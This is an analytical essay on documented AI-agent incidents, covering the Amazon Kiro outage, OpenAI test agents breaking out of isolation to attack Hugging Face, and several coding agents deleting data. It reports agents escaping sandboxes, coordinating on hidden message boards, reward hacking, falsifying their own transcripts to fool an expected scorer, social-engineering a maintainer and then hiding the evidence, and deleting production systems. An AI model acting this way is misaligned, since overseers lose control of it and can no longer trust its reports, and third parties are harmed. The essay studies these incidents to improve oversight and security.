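Amazon's best argument is that anyone with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. Engineers made destructive mistakes long before they had AI tools, and a role that lets one person delete a live service without review is dangerous no matter who holds it. If AWS had treated the December outage as Kiro's failure, it might have adjusted Kiro and left the role's permissions unchanged, and an engineer could have caused the next outage. Peer review for production access protects against mistakes by both AI tools and engineers. The Replit and PocketOS cases support this reasoning, since tighter permissions would have stopped the agents in both.

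Amazon also had some grounds for calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". If engineers use AI tools for most of their changes, most outages will involve an AI tool even if the tools cause none of them. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but replies that a person didn't. That is fair, but how often people and agents would each make it matters more. An engineer who knows that customers are using a service would probably hesitate before deleting its whole environment to repair a fault. If agents choose deletion even three times as often as engineers do, giving them engineers' access will cause more outages, even though a person could have caused every one. To show that this isn't happening, Amazon would need to publish how many changes its staff make with and without AI,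 and how many of each go wrong. Neither of its posts includes these numbers.

Amazon's argument also depends on why the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which nobody has published. If the misconfigured role exempted them from the usual rule, a deletion typed by hand would also have gone through, and Amazon is right. If AWS enforced the rule for manual changes but not for changes made through Kiro, the rule would have stopped a manual deletion, and Amazon's claim that the same thing could happen with "manual action" is wrong.

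The peer review that AWS added afterwards fits both explanations. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the review covers an agent's access to production.

Amazon was right to fix the access, and would have been even if Kiro had performed terribly. But the evidence it has published doesn't support describing the cause as "not AI".

### The records that would decide it

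The agent's log would show what the engineer asked for, what Kiro read and which commands it ran. If the engineer asked it to rebuild the environment, the claim that Kiro decided to do so would be wrong. If the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro came up with the deletion, Amazon could no longer say that AI wasn't a cause.

**The permissions in force** would show whether the same command would have worked if the engineer had typed it. A history of changes to the role would also show who made it too broad and whether other engineers had the same access.

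The approval history would show whether Kiro asked before deleting anything, how it worded the request, who answered, and whether AWS's two-person rule applied to that change.

The equivalent records for the March 2 outage are the wiki page, the AI tool's answer and the change the engineer then made. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the page did not give the bad advice outright. If so, a careful human reader might not have reached the same conclusion. Settling the dispute over the longer pattern would require a list of the incidents since the third quarter of 2025 and the changes that caused them.

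These records would still not show what an engineer would have done if given the same task as Kiro. Amazon could test that by building a copy of the December environment with the same fault and giving the task to Kiro and to several engineers who don't know about the outage.

Somarouthu (2026), a developer on the Kiro team, described a different agent in the August 2026 post *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. This agent investigates alarms in Kiro's own production systems. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. A human engineer reads its diagnosis and decides what to do. This arrangement would probably have prevented the December interruption, even with an engineer whose role was too broad, though the post is not a disclosure about that incident.

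## A break-in by a laboratory's own agents: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The dispute about Amazon's outages continues because only Amazon has the logs. A far more serious incident in July 2026 left a much fuller public record. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out about the attack a week after it ended.

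Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. The company described an intrusion by AI agents and said it didn't know which model powered them. It published a technical timeline in late July, and Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. On August 26 OpenAI (2026) released its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the most complete account of what had gone wrong inside the company since the spring. On the same day Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, and had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning.

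The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific software vulnerability and submit a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, according to Wijk and colleagues. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

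### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no action |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious network activity, and responders trace it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
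| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service that supplies software packages | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face detects an intrusion | It shuts the attackers out two days later |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
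| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI starts shutting down the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same attack |

OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21.

The July 5 response was competent but incomplete. Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes now list eight flaws credited to OpenAI, so OpenAI is not the only source for this part of the account. The responders dealt with the product flaw but missed that the agents were working together. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible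 for incident response. Its on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to such a board eight days earlier, but that information had not reached the people who needed it. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

The lack of action in May had another consequence. When OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11, the model could still reach messages from earlier agents, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*. By July, the model had learned to use improvised channels like this one.

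Even the July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face that same day, so its failure was in not noticing sooner. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* could give the impression that OpenAI knew and kept quiet.

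OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and tests. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but no outsider has checked it, and an attack is easier to detect once it is known. A tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff let the test continue. The more important change is probably a new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

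Hugging Face did better, though it wasn't fast either. The language-model system it uses to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion, which took place over a weekend. Hugging Face now makes sure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alerts about this attack didn't.

### The scale of the attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports "thousands" of agents on the board, which is too high.

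Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nearly 5,000 of these date from July 9 and 10, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the total overstates what they did inside. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. But hundreds of agents sharing what they learn can still succeed after many failures.

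The agents got in through exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's data processing. They ran commands on 41 production machines, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. The damage to customers seems to have been small, but Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and misused an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

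Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was a simulation. The agents did make real changes, however. OpenAI reports that they started their own programs on Hugging Face's systems and modified a private code repository, although that change never reached production.

### Why the agents went so far

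ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI says no model has ever answered 198 of them correctly. Those 198 are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An unsolved task may still be solvable, but Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models probably got some of their "correct" answers through shortcuts, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag.

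Only a correct flag earned a pass, so an agent that reported its task was impossible would have scored no better than one that did nothing. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, and it gave some agents far more room for reasoning than its customers get. Agents were more likely to end up on the message board if their task was harder or they worked on it for longer.

Training had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time that way. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

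The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a program's effects. But they all got software packages from the same internal service, and many used the same credential for it. Agents could leave traces there that others could read. The shared cache at Cline had the same weakness, since it connected jobs that were supposed to be separate.

Some of the credentials the agents used were available to anyone who visited Hugging Face's site. On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset there and posted them on the message board.

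As at PocketOS, agents that could state a rule did not always follow it. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

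### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face inferred from the attackers' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying the agents' reasoning.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They then spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

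OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence on motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, but 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and the solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. Forlini (2026) therefore goes too far in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* by reporting that the agents weren't after the answers. Still, Wijk and colleagues are a better source on motive than Hugging Face, which saw what the agents did but not their reasoning.

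How a company can prevent these break-ins depends partly on what the agents are looking for. If it is only the answers, the company can protect the places where it keeps them. But agents trying to find out how someone will judge their work may attack any system that could contain a clue, and some of these agents had little idea what they were looking for.

### The investigation as a record

OpenAI released the details gradually and under pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident two days after the company admitted responsibility. The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report. On July 25 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed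 on terms on July 29.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The plan had been to spend two days there with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They estimate that the agents in this larger set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages on the board. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

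The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded much that an outsider would want to know. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore doesn't cover the warning signs in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its remedies, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

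The three investigators could not read all this material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators took some time to notice. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they admit that they might not have noticed if it had.

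#### Falsified logs

Agents developed ways to make the transcript's record of a command differ from what had really happened. Wijk and colleagues found falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to hide their cheating from the scorer they expected, not from human investigators.

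This doesn't show that the other 93% are accurate, because a search like this is most likely to find the clumsiest falsifications. The investigators know that their search missed several cases, and they can't rule out subtler ones. But the agents had to take visible steps before falsifying anything, so someone who reads a whole transcript carefully has a good chance of seeing where it stops being reliable.

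OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, a log would have been better evidence than the agent's confession, but a log is only reliable if the agent can't alter it. Hugging Face reduced this problem by recovering the agents' logs from the application they had taken over and comparing them with logs from its own platform. An agent would have had to falsify both sets of logs in the same way to escape notice.

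#### The missing prompt

Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified vulnerability and said they would fail if they used another approach. OpenAI has since run the test with the prompt and surrounding software from its products, and reports that this setup can make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. If so, the prompt may have been an important factor in July. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay inside the sandbox.

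#### Was it too restricted?

Critics say the investigation was too restricted because the company under investigation chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could edit the result. Some also object that the method would fail against agents that seriously tried to deceive human investigators. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgment when drafting and negotiating changes.

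They still consider the investigation a success. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) calls OpenAI's cooperation "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". A misalignment incident is one in which an AI system pursues something its developers did not want.

Giving these three outsiders access to agents' unedited reasoning let them correct the usual explanation of the attack, which is a valuable precedent, but the investigation's limited scope is a much worse one. Nearly everything the public knows about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI, and the investigators didn't see its report before publication or check its claims. Their work is therefore not independent confirmation that OpenAI responded well or has fixed the problem. The next investigation of this kind should cover the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour, because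 deciding to stop testing in late June could have prevented the attack.

### What ordinary companies can learn

Few companies will run tens of thousands of agents at once, let alone with hacking as their task, reduced safeguards and enough computing power to continue for days. OpenAI says its product filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. Its preliminary tests suggest that a second model, which reviews risky actions, would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's coding agent would attack a stranger. But a hundredfold reduction in risk still leaves some risk when very many people use the same model.

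Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models to make them less inclined to cheat or to attack systems outside their task, a change its customers can't make for it.

OpenAI's trouble began in May with tasks that depended on files the agents couldn't get. The same could easily happen at the music site if an owner asks the agent to import a teacher's calendar and forgets to attach it. The owners should tell the agent that "the file is missing" is an acceptable answer. They should also limit what it can access, because it may not always stop after reporting that a file is missing.

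They can keep the agent's log on a machine where the agent can't change it, and compare it with the database's own log if something goes wrong. They should also agree that any of them may stop the agent as soon as they see something odd, without having to prove that it is dangerous. For a team with one agent, an unnecessary pause causes very little disruption.

An ordinary company is more likely to be in Hugging Face's position than in OpenAI's. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A team of three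 may not have the hardware for this, but it can find out in advance who could do the analysis.

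## What the incidents have in common and where they differ

Eight of the cases so far have enough published detail to compare. Six are incidents in the strict sense, and the other two, Lovable and Moltbook, are vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated on live data.

| Case | Trigger | Access the system held or gave | Missing barrier | Who noticed | Repair | Who published the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
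| Lovable, 2025 | A visitor edits a request | Strangers could read whole tables | Row-level access rules | An outside researcher | Left to each app's owner | Palmer, who works for a competitor |
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent ignores a typed freeze | Write access to live data | A separate development database | The customer | Replit recovered the data | The customer, then Replit |
| Amazon, December 2025 | An agent rebuilds a live environment | An engineer's overly broad role | A second person's approval | Unpublished | AWS added peer review | Unnamed employees through the FT, then Amazon |
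| Moltbook, January 2026 | A visitor queries the database | Strangers could read tokens and edit posts | Row-level access rules | Outside researchers | The owner closed the tables in three hours | Wiz |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | An agent cleans up with the wrong state file | Power to delete all of production | Deletion protection, independent backups | The owner | AWS found a hidden snapshot | The owner |
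| Cline, February 2026 | A stranger plants text in a bug report | Any command, plus a shared cache | A wall between sorting and release jobs | A researcher, later a security company | A clean release and a revoked token | The researcher, then Cline |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An agent meets a credential mismatch | A token that could delete production disks | A deletion delay, independent backups | The founder | Railway restored its offsite copies | The founder, then Railway |
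| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents look for clues about a test's scorer | Internet access and exposed credentials | Isolation that held | Hugging Face's alert system | New machines and credentials | Both companies and outside investigators |

The Amazon row follows the press reports, and Amazon disputes that AI was the cause.

### Access, stops and backups

Excess access appears in every row, but this finding is weaker than it looks. Damage always requires access, so anyone who works backwards from a loss will find some access that seems excessive. Whether the task needed that access is more informative. Sorting Cline's bug reports didn't require running commands, and fixing a staging problem at PocketOS didn't require deleting a production disk. At DataTalks.Club, however, the agent did need some power to delete in the AWS account that held production, because Grigorev had asked it to delete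 duplicates there. He lacked a boundary between those duplicates and the course platform.

Usable credentials were accessible at Moltbook, Cline, PocketOS and Hugging Face. At Replit, DataTalks.Club and Amazon, the agent already had enough access to do the damage without having to find credentials.

In four of the six incidents, a safeguard against the damaging step already existed but didn't cover the route that the agent or attacker took. Railway delayed deletions from its dashboard but not from its API. Terraform normally asks for confirmation, but the agent's command skipped it. Cline required a human to approve each release, but the attacker published directly to npm. AWS normally required a second person's approval, but not for this change. Replit had only a typed instruction. A team can therefore have a confirmation step and still be exposed, so it should check whether every route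 to a deletion or release passes through that step.

Only two customers in the table, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, lost their backups along with their data, which made those incidents far more frightening than the others. Both recovered their data from a copy they couldn't see and hadn't arranged.

### Three deletions in autumn 2026

Three later losses fit this pattern, although the role of AI is in dispute in one of them.

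In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data and had to rebuild a testing environment. That environment contained junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. The agent's clean-up script treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live files and deleted those. It also ruined the local Git repository, so the project's history was lost too, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that the agent apologised.

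Such losses have involved more than one company's agent. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 240 GB of data to Codex after redirecting several Windows folders to a second drive.

In October the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit of the whole season had been lost. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted everything. TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed the "human factor" and a backup that hadn't worked, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The raw footage survives, but the producers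 have to edit the season again, and *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives 2027 as the new date.

Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, treats TV4's denial as settling the matter, at least in the headline. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) presents the AI claim as disputed, which is fairer. Lindqvist denied that an agent had "acted independently", but her denial could still be true if an agent caused the deletion after somebody told it to tidy a server. She also works for the broadcaster, while the deletion happened at the production company. The AI claim comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper, and only the failed backup is reasonably clear.

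William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of constitutional law notes and the current syllabus when Claude, assigned to renumber pages, deleted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

How much each of them lost depended much more on their backups than on what caused the deletion. Baude's backups were with another company, the developer's were in the same project as the originals, and the Swedish producers' backup didn't work. A separate, tested copy would have helped the producers equally whether an agent or an editor had caused the deletion.

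### Where the cases divide

Only the Cline incident involved an outside human attacker. Hugging Face was also attacked, but no human had ordered the attack. A perfect defence against prompt injection would therefore have changed only one of the eight incidents in the table. These eight are the best-documented cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. More than half of the 94 real-world records in the Agent Incident Registry involve an attacker.

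The incidents also differ in whether people granted the agent its access or the agent found it. People granted the access at Replit, DataTalks.Club and Amazon, while the agent found it at PocketOS and Hugging Face. At Cline, the company had granted the sorting agent its tools, and the attacker used them to get a token. The owners of the music site could check what they have granted in a few minutes by listing the permissions of the agent's database account. To know what the agent could find, they would have to search its machine for every old key they had saved in a file and forgotten, because nobody keeps a list of those.

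Whether the fault lies in code or in an agent's action affects who notices it and when. Outsiders found the flaws at Lovable and Moltbook, and could have found them weeks earlier or later. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the owners noticed soon after the data was gone. The incident involving 48,000 files fits both categories. The agent wrote a script with an ordinary bug, which someone could have caught by testing it on a folder with junctions. But the agent ran the script immediately, leaving almost no time to find the bug before it did harm.

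### What the larger collections count

Eight cases chosen for their good documentation can't show how widespread the pattern is. Larger collections help somewhat, but each counts something different.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases where agents acted clearly against the user's intention. It listed 44 incidents in June 2026, and The Decoder reported the same number after the attack on Hugging Face. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, such as by breaking out of a sandbox, and for deception, such as lying to users (METR, 2026). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both.

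None of the agents in the catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. METR reached that conclusion before July, when agents at OpenAI learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

The number 44 is a very poor measure of scale. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only the most interesting cases. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic publishes such cases, so its large share doesn't show that its models behave worst. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes further cases that OpenAI released in September. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report from later that month that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands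 of episodes.

The deletions at Replit and PocketOS are in a much broader collection. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) narrowed 3,754 records from two incident catalogues to 695 in which an interaction between people and a deployed agent went wrong. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and a record can belong to several. They also separated the 453 cases in which the user took part in each of the agent's contributions from the 242 in which the agent took the lead. Some of their categories resemble features of the eight cases.

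| Feature of the eight cases | Nearest category | Records | Agent took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action beyond the task | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| Access carried over from another purpose | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| No chance to stop the step in time | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| A stop that didn't work | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
| No way to undo the damage | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |

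So the features do recur outside the famous cases. But Wang and colleagues define an agent loosely enough to include a companion chatbot and a smart speaker that played music at 2 AM, so most of the 695 incidents have little to do with credentials or databases. They warn that the counts reflect what somebody documented, and they draw no conclusions from which counts are larger. In a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 should have been included, which suggests that it missed about 230 incidents in all.

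A collection of this kind also repeats its sources' mistakes. Wang and colleagues state as fact that Amazon's agent bypassed a two-person approval, but Amazon disputes this. They also write that more than 170 Lovable apps shipped with a login check that worked backwards. Palmer found a different flaw in 170 projects, missing or inadequate database rules, so they probably merged two findings.

Wang and colleagues mainly conclude that the form a failure takes depends more on how people deploy an agent than on the model's ability. The eight cases support this. If PocketOS's host had delayed deletions, Crane would have cancelled the agent's command. The 695 records don't test the conclusion, because nobody ran the same model on the same task under two arrangements. Their list of ways an approval step can fail is better supported. The agent may get around it, the most dangerous command may not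 require it, or the people who approve may stop reading the requests. They also describe an agent that began deleting a researcher's email and kept going while she sent it stop commands from her phone. By the time she got to her computer to end the process, she had lost more than 200 emails. None of the eight cases tested whether the owner could stop an agent midway, and a team could easily overlook this.

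A smaller study, *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), gives a very different picture. It analysed 150 failures in live systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that passes documents to a language model. Of these failures, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. Each had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted the engineers on duty.

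| Where the failure began | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | 38 |
| Generating text | 31 |
| Using tools | 29 |
| Coordinating the steps | 28 |
| Passing data between components | 24 |

Only about 4% of the 150 incidents involved a system that gained extra permissions through its tools. Half of the 150 were silent failures, in which the system kept producing wrong output while its health checks passed. These went unnoticed for an average of 4.2 days. In one, a search component returned mostly irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained.

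Paul and Nandy's findings suggest that dramatic deletions are a small part of what goes wrong when companies use AI. Excess access could still be a serious problem, because they weren't counting agents with access to production, and four days of bad answers may do less damage than the nine-second deletion at Railway. The open-source reports lean towards two popular toolkits, and outsiders can't check the anonymous reports. In one doubtful anecdote, 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 between two programs and then failed an equality test, but both programming languages would normally store those as the same number.

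Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has by far the most records, with 3,607 unverified user complaints. An AI model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and 49 as misuse of credentials, and rated about 79% of all the complaints as negligible or minor. If the labels are roughly right, users complain far more often about agents destroying things with access they already have than about agents using credentials they shouldn't. But users are likely to notice damage such as a deleted folder, and may not notice the misuse of a credential if it does no damage.

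### Old failures or a new risk?

People who have studied these incidents disagree about what kind of problem they are. Ori Segal argued that the Binance theft was a familiar kind of access control failure that now happens faster, and Amazon argued the same about its December outage. The researchers cited by Axios believe that an agent that looks for a way around an obstacle is a new kind of risk, and that better access controls alone won't be enough.

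Most of the table supports the first view. Database rules, separate development systems, deletion protection and narrow tokens all existed before AI agents, and each would have prevented or contained at least one of these cases. In seven of the eight, an ordinary control that nobody had applied would have prevented or limited the harm. Hindsight inflates this count, since almost any loss looks preventable once its cause is known. Speed also matters less than people suggest, because a person's mistaken command could have deleted PocketOS's disk in seconds too.

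In the eighth incident, which involved Hugging Face, OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they got out through flaws in another company's software. They then worked together for days on a goal nobody had given them. The newsletter Platformer reports that investigators found only three to six cases of an agent even briefly considering whether to alert a human. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security think tank IST, places that summer's incidents at Level 2 on a five-level scale for loss of control that starts at zero.

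An incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute is even harder to describe as a failure of access control. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody else pointed out the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Limiting an agent's permissions on its owner's systems would do little to prevent this, because anyone on the internet can open an account and write a friendly message. Cutting the agent off from the internet would stop it, but would also prevent a lot of useful work.

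This behaviour extends beyond one or two companies. Transluce's public list, *Incident Investigations*, includes a volunteer's report that MiniMax, Grok and GLM models tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, though nobody has established that any succeeded. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) also addressed patterns across the industry.

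Most of this evidence comes from tests, however, and the agents at OpenAI were unusually persistent and had reduced safeguards. Among the customers in the table, only PocketOS had an agent that looked for a way around an obstacle. Its case is the most useful for judging the dispute because it offers support for both sides. A narrower token would have stopped the deletion, which is consistent with the first view. But an ordinary maintenance script would have printed an error and stopped at the credential mismatch, whereas the agent read through unrelated files until it found a key that worked.

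The first view is therefore right about the remedies, but teams have to apply them more carefully than it implies. A forgotten token in an old file used to be dangerous mainly if a thief got onto the machine. Now an agent that the team installed may find and use it while working on a task. A team that uses agents has in effect given them every credential they can read, and it has to set each credential's permissions accordingly.

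## Why agent failures leave a thinner public record than code flaws

Suppose the owners of the music site also give away their booking calendar as a software package, which 400 other small businesses have installed. In October a stranger finds a flaw in the package, but nobody exploits it. In November the owners ask their own agent to cancel one teacher's Thursday lessons, and the agent cancels every teacher's lessons and emails 212 students. Other companies will hear about the flaw rather than the agent's mistake, even though only the mistake did real harm.

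### A flaw in a published package

A developer at a swimming school that uses the calendar finds that changing a number in its export link downloads a stranger's bookings. The developer emails the calendar's owners privately, as *The CVE Program Explained* (2026), a guide for people who find flaws, advises doing before requesting a CVE number. The guide's rule of thumb is that a flaw probably qualifies if it could affect another user of the same software, and this one could affect 399 other users.

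Only a numbering authority can issue a CVE number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define this as an organisation permitted to assign CVE numbers and publish the records. Many large software companies are numbering authorities for their own products. The music site isn't one, so its owners apply to MITRE, a non-profit that acts as the authority of last resort. If the owners refuse or never answer the email, the developer can apply instead, and MITRE will accept the request if it finds the claim unique and valid.

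So a supplier can't keep a flaw off the list by ignoring it. Lovable objected to its entry, which is still listed, labeled "Disputed".

The number starts as "Reserved", meaning an authority has allocated it but published no details, as Radical Notion's *The CVE Lifecycle* explains. This gives the owners time to write a patch. When they release it as version 2.3.1, the record becomes "Published", with a description of the flaw and the affected products. The authority can update the record later, or reject it if it is a duplicate.

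NIST then adds a severity score, the type of weakness and standardised product names, according to Newman's *Anatomy of a CVE*. But submissions rose by about 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST now sets priorities, so many records wait for these details, as Little CMS complains in *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026). GitHub also keeps a database of advisories. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that the advisories GitHub has reviewed include a severity rating and the affected versions, and often point to the code change that fixed the flaw.

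A program at each business can automatically compare the installed version with the version numbers in the advisory and warn the business to update, so the owners of the music site don't need to know who the 400 are.

### A wrong action by a private agent

Palmer and Wiz discovered the flaws at Lovable and Moltbook by sending requests to public websites, but nobody can discover an agent's past mistake that way. In the case of the cancelled lessons, the students see a cancellation and then an apology for a "technical error", and no outsider finds the agent's mistake.

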